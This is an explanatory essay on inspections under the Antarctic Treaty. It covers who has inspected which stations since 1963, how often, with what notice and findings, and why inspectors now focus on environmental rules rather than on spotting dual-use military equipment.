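The United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union in 1956 to photograph it without its consent, and recovered its first satellite photographs in August 1960. Companies now sell satellite images to anyone, including states with no right to inspect. These images show details as small as about 30 centimetres, the limit the 1992 treaty set for images taken from planes. In 2023, analysts in Washington used such images to follow China's construction of its new station on Inexpressible Island.

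For routine monitoring, satellites are usually the better tool. They need no runway, put nobody at risk and can return to the same site many times. The inspectors at Molodezhnaya had to accept the snow cover they found that day, but a satellite operator could have tried again later in the summer or compared the site with images from earlier years. Cloud and the long polar night block ordinary cameras. Radar satellites can produce images through both, but radar images are harder to interpret.

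A plane still has some advantages over a satellite. It can fly below the cloud and photograph the sides of buildings, and its crew can turn back for another look at something odd. A government that sends a plane is also openly exercising a treaty right. After its 2010 inspections, Australia sent its draft findings to the countries it had inspected so that they could correct errors, then gave the full report to the Consultative Meeting. A government can present a satellite image at the same meeting, but may hesitate if the image comes from an intelligence agency and would reveal how well its satellites work.

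These advantages justify keeping Article VII(4), which costs nothing when no one uses it, but not making many expensive flights over places that satellites already cover well. Neither satellites nor planes can show what a machine inside a building is for, so when that is in doubt, someone has to go inside.

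## How often have Antarctic inspections been made, and by whom?

Inspectors have visited Antarctic stations about 340 times since 1963, in a little over sixty inspection campaigns. An inspection campaign is an expedition that usually covers several stations, and a station inspection is a visit to one of them. The United States, Britain and Australia took part in most of the visits. A few easily reached stations received far more visits than the rest, and inspectors have never been to some others.

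### The first rounds

New Zealand, Australia and Britain were the first governments to use Article VII. They inspected American stations in 1963, according to *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica*, a news report on Papers Past. All three were claimants, the states that had seemed to have the most to lose from the article. They were also allies of the United States, so they could establish the practice with little risk of a quarrel.

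In November 1963, the State Department announced that it had appointed nine observers, a mix of scientists and officials, to inspect other countries' bases that season. *Polar Bases To Be Inspected By U.S*, on Papers Past, adds that New Zealand was the only other signatory that had officially said it would inspect.

The American inspections took place in January 1964. The State Department names six observers, in two groups. Hawkins, Buckley and Rathjens visited Argentine, Chilean and British stations. Guthrie, Ruina and Scheffer, with the interpreter Michel Ivy, visited French, New Zealand and Soviet stations.

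The second group reached its first Soviet station, Vostok, on 12 January, after a 706-mile flight from the American base at McMurdo. *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny*, on Papers Past, reports that this was the first of three flights also carrying US Navy construction workers and parts for a 130-foot antenna they were to build at Vostok for a joint study of cosmic rays. The inspectors went on to Mirny, the main Soviet base, also visited New Zealand's Scott Base, and were back at McMurdo by 18 January, according to *Antarctic Inspectors* (1964), a report in The Press.

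None of these reports mentions obstruction by the Soviet staff. Relations between the two expeditions were already good. Three days before the inspectors landed at Vostok, the heads of the American naval and scientific programmes spent three hours at Mirny with Somov, the leader of the Soviet expedition. *American Antarctic Leaders Visit Russian Base* (1964), also in The Press, included a photograph of them together. The visits therefore show that the Soviet Union honoured the clause, but not how it would have treated inspectors who arrived during a dispute.

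The observers submitted their findings in May 1964, in the U.S. State Department's *Report of United States Observers on Inspection of Antarctic Stations 1963–64* (1964). They evidently found nothing that the US government considered a breach, because in December 1966 US officials said all twelve signatories were complying with the treaty. A new American team was then about to inspect Argentine, Australian, French, Japanese, South African, British and Soviet stations, according to the catalogue entry for the U.S. State Department's *Report of United States observers on inspection of Antarctic stations* (1967). Over the two campaigns, the United States visited stations of nine of the other eleven signatories, all except Belgium and Norway.

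### The count to 2026

The most detailed count is by an Argentine diplomat, Conde Garrido (2023), in *Participación argentina en inspecciones antárticas*. Using the Treaty Secretariat's inspections database, he found 60 campaigns and 335 station inspections in the 62 years since the treaty took effect. That is about one campaign a year, with five or six stations in each.

In 2016, researchers at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand had reached a higher count of 386 inspections. Conde Garrido counted only visits to scientific and logistical stations, which almost certainly explains the difference. He left out ships, refuges, protected areas and historic sites, which inspectors also visit and the database also records. Tourist ships account for part of the gap, since inspectors boarded 21 of them between 2004 and 2014.

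Official American figures can mislead in the other direction. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Ensure Environmental Protections of the Antarctic* (2024) lists 15 "unannounced inspections of facilities" by the United States, more than by any other country. Conde Garrido puts the American total at 100 because he counted stations, whereas the White House counted campaigns.

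The pandemic stopped inspections after the summer of 2019–20. Governments have since reported at least three more campaigns:

- In December 2023, Australian observers inspected two stations and a supply ship, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections December 2023*. The stations were Dumont d'Urville, which is French, and Robert Guillard, which France runs with Italy.
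- In the same season, France inspected Australia's Casey station, as Polar Journal reported.
- In January 2026, American officials inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills, an ice-free stretch of coast in East Antarctica. Muntean (2026), in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*, counts this as the sixteenth US inspection and the first since 2020.

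These bring the totals to at least 63 campaigns and 342 station inspections. The parties welcomed the American report at the Hiroshima meeting in May 2026, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026).

### Who inspects

Conde Garrido credits 100 of the 335 station inspections to the United States, 93 to Britain and 46 to Australia, and concludes that these three countries made just over 70 per cent of them. The true share is somewhat lower, because he counts a joint visit once for each country that took part, as when British and Australian observers entered a station together in 2005.

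Britain reached its high total in only eight campaigns, which averaged almost twelve stations each, while the fifteen American campaigns up to 2020 averaged fewer than seven. Seven of the eight British campaigns were joint.

Any Consultative Party may carry out inspections, but in practice some governments mostly inspect and others mostly receive inspectors. By 2021, 23 of the 29 Consultative Parties had taken part in at least one inspection. The six that had not were Bulgaria, Ecuador, India, Poland, Ukraine and Uruguay, although Uruguay had placed an observer with an Argentine and Chilean team in 2018–19. Uruguay's Artigas station had been inspected 12 times and Poland's Arctowski station 11 times.

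Even governments on poor terms have let each other's inspectors in. In the summer of 1988–89, a joint British and New Zealand team inspected two Argentine stations, Orcadas and San Martín. Britain and Argentina had fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and did not restore diplomatic relations until 1990. Both also claim the land where the stations stand. These inspections are better evidence than the friendly visits of 1964 that the clause works between adversaries.

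### Which stations they visit

Russia's Bellingshausen station had received 15 inspections, more than any other. Artigas, China's Great Wall and South Korea's King Sejong had each received 12, Arctowski 11 and Brazil's Comandante Ferraz 10. All six are in the South Shetland Islands, off the northern tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, which is the easiest part of Antarctica to reach. Together they had received 72 of the 335 station inspections, more than a fifth.

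Inspectors have neglected much of the rest of the continent. The *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017), an Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting working paper by the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, lists 40 facilities that no one had inspected since the Madrid Protocol took effect in 1998. Inspectors had never visited 34 of them, including China's Kunlun and Japan's Dome Fuji, both high on the inland ice sheet.

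The list is less alarming than it looks, because half of the 34 facilities were camps or refuges rather than stations, and only one, Russia's Progress station, was open all year. The United States pointed out that the list did not show which stations were still in use. Australia argued that inspectors' limited resources should go to major facilities, which pose a greater risk to the environment. That is sensible for preventing fuel spills, but a government with something to hide could put it at a remote site that inspectors are known to ignore.

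Some important stations have also gone a long time without an inspection. Australia's 2023 inspection of Dumont d'Urville was the station's first since 1995, according to the Australian Antarctic Division. As of the 2017 list, Mirny, which the Americans inspected in 1964, had not been inspected since 1994. The American team of January 2026 did reach Progress, the Russian station in the Larsemann Hills.

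Inspections also cluster in time. Australian observers made the first inspections of South Korea's Jang Bogo station and the Chinese facility on Inexpressible Island on 5 January 2020. American officials inspected both about five weeks later, along with Italy's Mario Zucchelli station, according to HSToday's *U.S. Government Team Conducts Inspections in Antarctica*. The second visit gave the United States its own evidence, but the other parties would have learned much more from a visit to a station that nobody had inspected for decades.

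### What it costs to get there

Geography explains much of this pattern. Most of Antarctica's stations are scattered along the coast of a continent larger than Europe. In Australia's 2020 campaign, inspectors travelled 10,000 kilometres to see six stations, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*. In the South Shetlands, however, a team with a ship can visit several stations without going far.

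France told the other parties in 2017 that suitable experts struggle to find the time for inspections, and that the main expense is logistics rather than the experts' air fares. Even a large programme depends on its ships. The American team of February 2020 travelled on the Coast Guard icebreaker Polar Star, and the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, has warned that losing American-controlled ships would weaken the country's ability to inspect.

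Cost and distance are only part of the explanation, because even a country with the ships, bases and legal right to inspect may not do so unless someone in its government makes it a priority. Argentina is one of the countries closest to Antarctica, has run a station there continuously since 1904 and has 13 stations. It inspected an American station in 1965–66, then made no more inspections for almost thirty years. By 2021 it had taken part in only five campaigns, covering 15 stations. Conde Garrido attributes the recent increase in inspections to officials who pressed for them inside the government. In 2013–14 these officials sent teams to inspect Argentina's own stations as practice.

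### The rise of joint campaigns

Governments can share the cost by inspecting together. Only five of the 34 campaigns up to 2000 were joint, all in 1988 or later, compared with 11 of the 26 after 2000. The parties agreed in 1991 that joint inspections should be encouraged.

Typically, a country with a ship invites others that lack one. Italy and South Korea joined an inspection campaign in early 1993 at Britain's invitation, according to the three governments' report. In February 2005, observers from Britain, Australia and Peru travelled on the Royal Navy icebreaker Endurance, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. They inspected six Argentine stations, among others.

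Joint campaigns have brought in new participants. The 2017 working paper lists 20 countries that had inspected since 1998, 12 of them only once. Nine of those 12 inspected as part of a joint campaign, while Finland, Japan and China inspected alone.

Joint teams also bring more languages and kinds of expertise, and South Africa argued that they are more objective. The inspected state has a harder time dismissing a finding as hostile when two governments agree on it, especially if they are rivals. The United States and Russia sent a joint team in January 2012, which the U.S. State Department (2012) called the first joint inspection by either country. (Conde Garrido lists an American campaign with Britain and New Zealand in 2005–06, so either one of these sources is mistaken or they define "joint" differently.) The American and Russian team went to China's Zhongshan station and India's Bharati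 station, neither of which had been inspected before.

Joint inspections have drawbacks. Australia warned that they are often harder to plan, and Germany wanted no more than three countries in each. Argentina objected to teams in which one country does the work and the other sends a single guest. The United States opposed any official preference for joint inspections, and noted that planning early with many partners makes it harder to keep a visit secret from the station being inspected.

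The parties could have shared the work more fully by having the Consultative Meeting appoint inspectors, but as of 2017 it had never used that power. South Africa and ASOC, an environmental coalition, suggested that richer parties pay for joint inspections with parties that could not afford their own, or offer them transport. Germany proposed charging tourists a fee to fund inspections of tourist ships and popular landing sites. These ideas might allow more parties to inspect, but inspectors wouldn't reach more remote stations unless someone also paid for the longer journey.

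In 2023–24, France and Australia inspected each other's stations, which are 1,300 kilometres apart on the same coast. This saves money, but friendly neighbours are the governments least likely to suspect each other.

### How likely is an inspection to catch a breach?

The 335 station inspections over 62 years average 5.4 a year. At that rate, if there are about 76 stations, each would be inspected roughly once every 14 years. The number of stations has varied, and CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian* puts it at around 80 today, which would lengthen the interval only to about 15 years.

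Suppose a state breaks the treaty at one station for a limited time, such as by keeping a forbidden weapon there for two years. Assume that visits arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that any visit during the breach reveals it. If *r* is the average number of visits a year and *t* is the length of the breach in years, the chance that no visit occurs during the breach is e^(−*rt*), so the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

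At an average station, *r* is 335 ÷ (62 × 76), or about 0.071, so inspectors would catch a two-year breach about 13 per cent of the time. At Bellingshausen, *r* is 15 ÷ 62, or about 0.24, and the chance rises to 38 per cent. Esperanza, the most inspected Argentine station, is between the two, with eight inspections.

| | Average time between visits | Chance of catching a two-year breach | Chance of catching a ten-year breach |
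|---|---|---|---|
| Average station | 14 years | 13% | 51% |
| Esperanza | 8 years | 23% | 72% |
| Bellingshausen | 4 years | 38% | 91% |

Whether inspectors detect a breach depends heavily on how long it lasts. They have a fair chance of finding a permanent installation, which a state would have to hide for decades, but will probably miss something the state can bring in and remove within a couple of years.

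The assumptions make most of these figures too high. Visits bunch together, as at Jang Bogo in 2020, and a second visit five weeks after the first adds little to the chance of catching a breach. Inspectors also travel in the southern summer, so they would miss a breach that began and ended during the winter. A visit may also fail to reveal a breach. Conde Garrido quotes two specialists in Antarctic environmental management, Sánchez and Njaastad, who point out that inspections normally last less than a day and give only a superficial picture. If a visit revealed a breach only half the time, the chance of catching a two-year one at an average station would fall to 7 per cent.

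However, governments do not choose stations to inspect at random. According to Muntean, a former State Department adviser on Antarctica, the United States went to the Larsemann Hills in 2026 to answer questions about possible threats to its national security. If satellite images or an informant point to a particular station, the historical average is a poor predictor of how soon inspectors will get there.

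Without such a lead, the parties would need to make about 26 station inspections a year to have an even chance of catching a breach lasting two years at an average station. That is nearly five times their average so far. At the usual size of a campaign, it would mean four or five expeditions every summer instead of one.

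## What happens during an Antarctic inspection, and does it come without warning?

An Antarctic inspection is usually a guided tour of a few hours, at a station that has had at least a day's notice. Inspectors still have the right to arrive unannounced, but they seldom use it fully because they often need their hosts' help to arrive safely. The American campaign of November 2006 is a good example of the procedure because the inspectors recorded how much notice each station had and what they found despite the notice.

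### Naming the observers and reaching the stations

On 27 October 2006, the United States sent the other treaty parties a diplomatic note naming six observers. According to the US State Department, three were its own officials, two came from the Environmental Protection Agency and one came from the National Science Foundation, which runs the US Antarctic programme. They left Punta Arenas in Chile on 12 November aboard the foundation's ship, the Laurence M. Gould, and entered the treaty area two days later.

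The note gave other governments 18 days' warning that American inspectors might be coming, but did not reveal where they would go. Australia named its observers 16 days before its first inspection of 2020, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections* for that year. A state could avoid giving even this much warning by naming observers years before it sent them, because the treaty sets no limit on how long an appointment lasts.

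The American team planned to inspect eight stations and completed six. Heavy ice kept it from reaching Argentina's San Martín, and Spain's Gabriel de Castilla had not yet opened for the summer. The six were all on or near the Antarctic Peninsula, where one ship could visit them within eight days.

Transport also shaped Australia's 2020 inspections. The four inspectors flew in on an American plane and used Italian helicopters to reach three stations around Terra Nova Bay. An Australian plane later took them to China's Taishan camp and Russia's Molodezhnaya station, and the Belarusian expedition drove them from Molodezhnaya to its own station nearby. On 23 January they also went to Russia's Progress station, which the 2017 list had shown as never inspected, but only for an "official visit". The Australian Antarctic Division describes the talks there, and at the nearby Chinese and Indian stations,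 as discussions about cooperation. Observers can therefore visit a neglected station without inspecting it, if their government prefers.

### A day at a station

The Gould docked at Britain's Rothera station on the evening of 19 November 2006, and the inspection began at 8:30 the next morning. The station manager briefed the inspectors and showed them round, which took about seven hours. The US State Department describes a similar routine elsewhere. Inspectors questioned whoever was in charge, looked at documents such as oil spill response plans, and walked through generator buildings, laboratories, clinics and stores.

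The walk lets inspectors check what staff have told them. At Russia's Bellingshausen station, staff told the American inspectors that they did not dispose of waste in landfill. About two kilometres from the main buildings, the team found abandoned fuel tanks full of mixed rubbish, and barrels leaking an oily substance into the snow.

Questioning is less reliable when the two sides don't share a language. The American team that visited Soviet stations in 1964 brought an interpreter. At China's Great Wall station in 2006, the station's meteorologist interpreted, so the inspectors relied on a member of the staff they were questioning. At Molodezhnaya in 2020, the Australians and their Russian hosts used translation software. France and the United States told the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's 2016–17 review of inspections that at least one inspector should speak the station's language.

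### How much warning stations get

US inspectors tried to warn nearly every station in 2006. Rothera had about three days' notice. The US State Department says this was a day more than usual because of heavy ice, so the usual notice was evidently two days.

| Station | Notice | Length of inspection | Problems the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothera (Britain) | About three days | Seven hours | Drums of waste outdoors; a rusted incinerator |
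| O'Higgins (Chile) | Some, through Chile's Antarctic institute | Five hours | Rusting drums of waste oil; a leaking incinerator |
| German Antarctic Receiving Station | None from the team | Brief | Staff unaware of any environmental assessment |
| Esperanza (Argentina) | About two days | Seven hours | About 30 drums of waste oil outdoors, some rusted |
| Bellingshausen (Russia) | One day | Three hours | Old fuel tanks full of waste; leaking barrels |
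| Great Wall (China) | About one day | Four hours | Leaking containers in a partly collapsed garage |

The team tried to warn every station it inspected except the German one. That station stands a few metres from O'Higgins, so the inspectors looked round it while they were there. The Germans may still have heard about the visit from their Chilean neighbours.

Some of the shorter notice was accidental, because the team had trouble contacting several stations. The telephone number listed for O'Higgins in the official directory belonged to a private home in Chile. The inspectors saw this more as a safety problem than as a chance for surprise, because a ship in distress might have the same difficulty.

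The State Department's report nevertheless described Article VII as a right to "on-site unannounced inspections", and the White House's 2024 count of "unannounced" American inspections evidently includes this campaign. Both use "unannounced" to describe what the treaty allows rather than how the inspectors carried out their visits.

Press and McGee explain that stations usually receive notice because of concern for the inspectors' safety. Australia made a similar point in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's review, adding that calling ahead can prevent a clash with other work and secure local transport. Inspectors can also hardly arrive by surprise when they need their hosts to prepare the runway. When Australia inspected Molodezhnaya, its team landed on a snow runway that the Russians maintained, seven kilometres from the station, and relied on them for transport, food and beds.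 Bad weather helped stretch the visit to nine days.

South Africa also argued to the review for notice because an unprepared station might not have the right people or information available. The 2006 inspections offer little support for this. Staff at O'Higgins, Esperanza, Bellingshausen and Great Wall had all been warned, but none could produce the environmental assessments the inspectors asked about, and several referred the inspectors to officials at home. Giving the stations more notice would have helped only if someone had also asked those officials to send the documents.

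The United States and ASOC, the environmental coalition, insisted in the review that inspectors must still be able to arrive without notice. The review's recommendations did not change that right. It has some value even if inspectors usually give notice, because a station can never be sure of being warned.

At the other extreme, Australia inspected France's Dumont d'Urville station in December 2023 after the two governments had agreed to inspect each other's stations that season. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections* for 2023, France gave the Australian team a completed inspection checklist before they left Hobart, took them south on its supply ship L'Astrolabe and housed them on board throughout. To protect their independence, the governments did not share draft reports until both inspections were over.

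The Australians still found things to criticise. They recommended that France install wastewater treatment and remove disused structures and stockpiled waste. They also asked it to check whether a non-native plant aboard L'Astrolabe, the ship they had been living on, complied with French law.

### What can a station hide in two days?

With a few hours' warning, staff could lock away papers, switch off a transmitter, clear a computer screen or agree on what to tell the inspectors. With a day or two, they could also move a small instrument or weapon to a hut or depot that the inspectors are unlikely to visit. Rothera alone managed more than 15 fuel and food depots around the peninsula in 2006, according to the US State Department. Staff could also hide things within a large station. The Australian Antarctic Division counted about 60 buildings at Molodezhnaya, spread over roughly four kilometres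 by three.

Large or fixed objects are much harder to hide. Station staff can't dismantle a runway, a big antenna or a row of fuel tanks in two days, and they usually have no ship waiting to take away heavy equipment. In 2006, Great Wall station was sending its processed waste back to China only about every two years. The launch complex for research rockets at Molodezhnaya was still standing in 2020, thirty years after the station first closed.

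In 2006, inspectors saw leaking barrels and heaps of scrap even though the stations had a day or more of warning. The stations do not seem to have been trying to hide these problems. Bellingshausen's manager had told the team that some waste was stored near the old tanks. The findings show that inspectors can still discover ordinary neglect after giving notice, but they provide little evidence about whether inspectors would find something small that a government was determined to conceal.

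Surprise would not completely solve that problem either, because staff can see a ship or plane approaching. At Rothera, the Gould was at the wharf all night before the inspection began. Arriving without notice would mainly leave a station without time to move things far away and consult its government.

### Refused entry, or just a locked door?

The 2006 American team reported "universal cooperation" from the stations it visited, and the 2020 and 2023 Australian teams reported full access. These are the inspecting governments' own accounts, written in diplomatic language. They also depend on what the inspectors asked to see, because hosts have no reason to refuse a team that follows its guide and asks for nothing awkward.

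Locked buildings have limited some inspections. Before Australian inspectors reached Germany's Gondwana station in 2020, Germany told them that it would be unoccupied and locked. The team therefore examined the outside and looked through the windows, according to the Australian Antarctic Division. Australian inspectors had also found the station locked in 2011. The only earlier inspection the Division mentions was an American one in 1988–89, so by 2020 inspectors may not have been inside for more than thirty years.

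A locked building is hard to reconcile with the duty to keep stations open to inspectors at all times, but Australia reported no breach of the treaty at Gondwana. That was reasonable for a small summer base belonging to a friendly government, but a less friendly government could make the same excuse. Germany could have avoided the problem by leaving a key at South Korea's Jang Bogo station, about two kilometres away.

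At Molodezhnaya, some rooms and buildings were secured, and others were too dangerous to enter. The Division does not say whether the inspectors asked the Russians to unlock any of the secured ones. In the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's review, Britain said that inspectors should follow a station's safety rules only if the rules do not hinder the inspection. That limit is sensible, but inspectors may struggle to tell a real hazard from an excuse to keep them out.

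### The draft report and the reply

Under the Madrid Protocol, the inspecting state must send its report to the governments it inspected and give them a chance to comment. The report and comments then go to all parties and the protocol's environmental committee. The next Consultative Meeting considers them, and they become public.

The replies can correct mistakes. In 2006, the American inspectors were unsure whether Great Wall had any equipment for containing oil spills, and China's polar agency later told them that it did. The agency also rejected some of their advice. It planned to replace certain fuel tanks soon and argued that sandblasting and repainting them first would do more environmental damage than waiting.

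Other replies left a disagreement unresolved. Bellingshausen's manager said nobody had carried out an environmental assessment before the station built a church in 2004. The Russian Antarctic Expedition, which runs the station, later replied that the church's permit had involved a review by the natural resources ministry. The US State Department published both versions, and no one is responsible for deciding which is right.

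Governments can also choose not to comment on a draft inspection report. China, Germany and Russia sent no comments on Australia's 2020 drafts about their stations. Russia stayed silent even though the inspectors had found contaminated ground, decaying buildings and a ruptured fuel tank at Molodezhnaya. South Korea had little to answer, because the inspectors had praised Jang Bogo's environmental standards. It sent minor editorial comments and corrections, and the Australian Antarctic Division included them in the final text.

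### Who makes sure that anything changes?

Inspectors' recommendations are not binding, as Argentina, Spain and the United States stressed in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's review. Argentina added that they express only the opinion of the state that made them, not the Meeting's. The United States pointed out that a government with limited money may reasonably put its own station operators' priorities ahead of the inspectors'.

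ASOC objected that reports would do little to strengthen the Madrid Protocol if nobody monitored what happened next, and most of those who answered wanted some way to assess progress. France and Britain suggested that inspected states report to the Meeting two or three years after an inspection on what they had done. Norway wanted to separate advice from breaches of the treaty, and thought a formal process might be useful for breaches.

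Norway's distinction is a good one, because a government should be free to ignore an inspector's opinion about where to store its fuel drums, but not a finding that it has broken the treaty. However, the review only asked the Meeting to discuss how inspected states "may wish to respond", and did not recommend any of these procedures.

For now, the surest way to find out whether a station has improved is to inspect it again. In 2001, American inspectors found scrap metal and other waste covering about a quarter of an acre of beach near Russia's Bellingshausen station. When the US State Department sent another team in 2006, the beach was clear, because an environmental group had helped the Russians remove the waste. But new waste was piling up in the old fuel tanks, and the potted plants that had worried the inspectors in 2001 were still there, without a permit. Russia promised to empty the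 tanks the following season. Bellingshausen gets frequent visits, so another team could soon check, but such a promise could go unchecked for many years at a station that inspectors seldom reach.

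## Why did Antarctic inspectors turn from weapons to waste, and could they still find a military breach?

The United States originally insisted on Article VII to make sure that Soviet stations were not military bases, but its inspectors in 2006 wrote mostly about leaking drums, missing paperwork and potted plants. The focus changed mainly because the Madrid Protocol gave inspectors a long list of environmental rules to check. They would probably still notice a missile site, but they would struggle to show that an antenna or a telescope served a military purpose, because the treaty allows the same equipment for science.

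### How the Madrid Protocol changed the questions

Observers may still look for weapons, but Article 14 of the protocol extended inspections to the environment, which gave them much more to check. Under Article I of the Antarctic Treaty, they judge one broad question, whether anyone is using a station for military ends. The protocol and its annexes contain detailed rules on waste, wildlife, pollution, protected areas and the assessment of new projects. Inspectors can check many of these rules by walking round a station, and some of the evidence, such as a photograph of a leaking drum, needs little interpretation.

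In *The utility of inspections*, Harding, Strachan and Innes (2016) describe the same shift from demilitarisation in the treaty's early days to environmental checks after the protocol. By 2005 the Australian Antarctic Program considered inspections to be "as much about environmental protection" as about peaceful science.

The inspection checklists show how far attention had shifted from weapons to waste. In 1995, three years before the protocol took effect, the Consultative Meeting recommended checklists for stations, ships, abandoned stations and waste sites. The station checklist in *Inspections Under Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty* has 111 numbered items under 21 headings. Fifteen items concern waste, and only five concern weapons or the armed forces: three on firearms and explosives, and two on military support and equipment. A satellite link with a military use would belong under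 the communications heading, which has a single item, "Communication facilities".

In 1993, British, Italian and South Korean inspectors used a form with a space for the proportion of military and civilian staff at each station. The 1995 list has separate entries for scientists and for people staying the winter, but none for soldiers. Inspectors are only to "describe any military support".

Counting items is a crude measure because one honest answer about military equipment could matter more than fifteen about waste. The lists are also optional. The Consultative Parties adopted a new version in 2010, which also covers tourism, and several of them stressed in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's 2016–17 review that it must not restrict what inspectors look into. France correctly noted that some items, such as those on telecommunications, go beyond the protocol. Inspectors who thought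 only of the protocol could easily skip telecommunications equipment, yet it is one of the few subjects on the list that bears directly on the ban in Article I.

### Who goes on inspections now

Two of the six Americans who inspected stations in January 1964, Ruina and Rathjens, were scientists who had helped run the Pentagon's advanced research agency and had first-hand knowledge of weapons programmes. Another, Scheffer, was a zoologist, so even the first American teams were not made up only of weapons experts. By 2006, half the American team came from environmental and science agencies.

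| | American inspections, January 1964 | American inspections, November 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules to check | Antarctic Treaty | Antarctic Treaty and Madrid Protocol |
| Specialists on the team | Included two weapons scientists and a zoologist | Included two environmental officials and one from the national science agency |
| Agreed checklist | None | The 1995 lists |
| Inspected states' right to comment on the draft | None in the treaty | Required by the protocol |
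| Main result | No breach that the US government made known | Leaking waste, rusted equipment and missing environmental assessments |

The 2016–17 review asked governments what skills an ideal inspection team would have. Their answers covered law, ecology, logistics, fuel and sewage systems, first aid, historic buildings, languages, photography and ships. Governments also wanted someone who could understand a station's science, which would help when inspecting a telescope. None of the listed skills concerned weapons, military communications or satellites.

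Britain did not want to prescribe who should be on a team, and Argentina said that a government should choose specialists to suit its objectives. A government can therefore send a signals engineer. But a government that followed the list would send people who were qualified to assess a sewage plant but poorly prepared to assess a satellite dish.

### What inspectors avoid writing

Tamm (2018), in *Peace vs. compliance in Antarctica*, found that even on the environment, very few inspection reports cite specific breaches of the protocol. Most contain no firm judgement, only a phrase such as "general compliance was observed" or a note about minor fuel spills. Tamm also found that inspectors tend to praise progress and acknowledge how hard it is to meet environmental standards.

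Good behaviour could explain some of the lack of firm findings, but not all of it. Bastmeijer (2018), in *Introduction*, cites a German study that documented breaches of environmental rules on the Fildes Peninsula. The stations there include Russia's Bellingshausen, China's Great Wall and Uruguay's Artigas, which are among the most inspected in Antarctica. Inspectors had plenty of chances to see what was wrong, so the lack of firm findings has more to do with how they write their reports than with where they go.

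Bastmeijer, who has advised the Dutch government on Antarctica, follows Tamm in attributing inspectors' reluctance to declare breaches to a system that relies on encouragement and has no sanctions. This reluctance makes some sense, because calling a spill a breach starts a legal quarrel, while recommending a new tank may get one installed. But it also makes inspection reports hard to use as evidence, because a reader who finds no mention of a breach can't tell whether the inspectors saw none or described one more gently.

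A review presented to the Consultative Meeting in Brasília in 2014 shows how sensitive governments are to much milder criticism. Nine countries, led by Britain, had identified recurring problems in ten years of inspection reports. According to *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in the journal Antarctic Science, inspectors from 15 countries had visited more than 50 stations, 10 ships, 13 historic monuments and 8 protected areas in that decade. The nine countries proposed measures such as installing fire alarms, handling waste better, and sharing internet bandwidth, power and water.

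The Meeting rejected nearly all of it. Some governments objected to having inspected states report what they had done about criticisms, arguing that this would treat inspectors' advice as more than advice and that compulsory reporting would infringe their sovereignty. Governments agreed on little except that the secretariat should archive inspection reports so that people could search them by station. Three years later, the 2016–17 review was still recommending a system in which a user could click on a station and find its past inspections.

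The editorial blames a legalistic attitude. The objectors had a point about non-binding advice, but governments that resisted a request to explain themselves about fire alarms and sewage seem unlikely to agree to answer questions about a military antenna.

### Did demilitarisation succeed, or did states stop asking?

One reading is that the ban on military activity worked, so inspectors moved on to problems that existed. In 1959 people worried that the United States or the Soviet Union would put ballistic missiles at its stations. No such site appeared. There was little military reason to build one, and satellites made hiding one much harder. Searching for missile silos on every visit would have wasted time better spent on problems such as fuel leaking into the snow.

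A less comfortable reading is that governments stopped asking hard questions because the answers could cause trouble. Inspectors depend on other countries' stations for runways, beds and transport, and their own stations may be inspected next. An environmental inspection lets a government use its treaty right without accusing anyone of cheating. On this view, the checklists, the choice of experts and the gentle wording all serve to avoid offence, and inspectors have found no military breach partly because they have not looked for one.

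The first reading is convincing about missile bases, since inspectors would see something that large whatever they had come to examine. It does not explain why teams have so little expertise in communications and satellites, which became more important to armed forces during the same decades. The second reading explains that better, although habit and limited budgets may have contributed as much as timidity.

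The United States still inspects partly to look for military activity. Its 2020 inspection was meant to check the bans on military measures and mining as well as safety and the environment, according to HSToday. The State Department also cited "prohibited military activities and mining" when describing its January 2026 inspection, which Muntean calls a surprise inspection. So a government can still use Article VII for its original purpose, but whether its inspectors could recognise a breach depends on what the inspected country is doing.

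### Why an antenna is harder to judge than a missile

A missile has no plausible use at a research station, but much of the equipment that worries governments today is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Article I allows military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose, so inspectors have to establish why the equipment is there.

Satellite ground stations are the most awkward case, because the same dish can collect pictures of clouds and sea ice or pictures of naval bases. Many weather and spy satellites circle the Earth from pole to pole, roughly every 100 minutes. A ground station near the equator can contact such a satellite on only a few of its circuits each day, but one in Antarctica can do so on most of them. This makes Antarctica a good place to collect both kinds of picture.

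Inspectors can photograph the dish, note where it points and watch a screen in the control room, but the host can arrange for that screen to show weather data. If the incoming data are encrypted, even a signals engineer may learn only that the dish is receiving something. Radio monitoring from a ship or satellite might help when the dish transmits, but a dish that only receives emits little to detect.

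Telescopes raise a similar problem. Cold, dry air and months of darkness make the Antarctic interior an excellent place for astronomy. A telescope that can follow a faint moving object can also track satellites, either to prevent collisions or to help an armed force target them. An inspector would learn more about how the telescope is used from its observing schedule and software than from the telescope itself.

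Military logistics staff work openly in Antarctica, so only their purpose is open to question. The US Antarctic programme relies on Operation Deep Freeze, an annual supply mission run by the armed forces. DVIDS's *MSC Concludes Operation Deep Freeze 2026 Cargo Operations in Antarctica* lists Air Force, Navy, Army and Coast Guard personnel among those taking part, in support of the civilian science agency. Flying fuel to a research station is plainly peaceful, but it also gives air crews practice in polar conditions, which would be useful in an Arctic war. Nobody could sensibly treat that practice as a breach, but it shows why inspectors learn so little from counting military personnel.

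| | Peaceful use | Possible military use | What inspectors can see | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite antenna | Receiving weather and ice data | Receiving images from spy satellites | The dish, its direction and the control room | Records of which satellites it contacts and who gets the data |
| Telescope | Astronomy | Tracking other countries' satellites | Its size, position and mounting | Observing schedules and software |
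| Military transport crew | Supplying a station | Bringing in forbidden equipment | The crew and that day's cargo | Flight records and full cargo lists |

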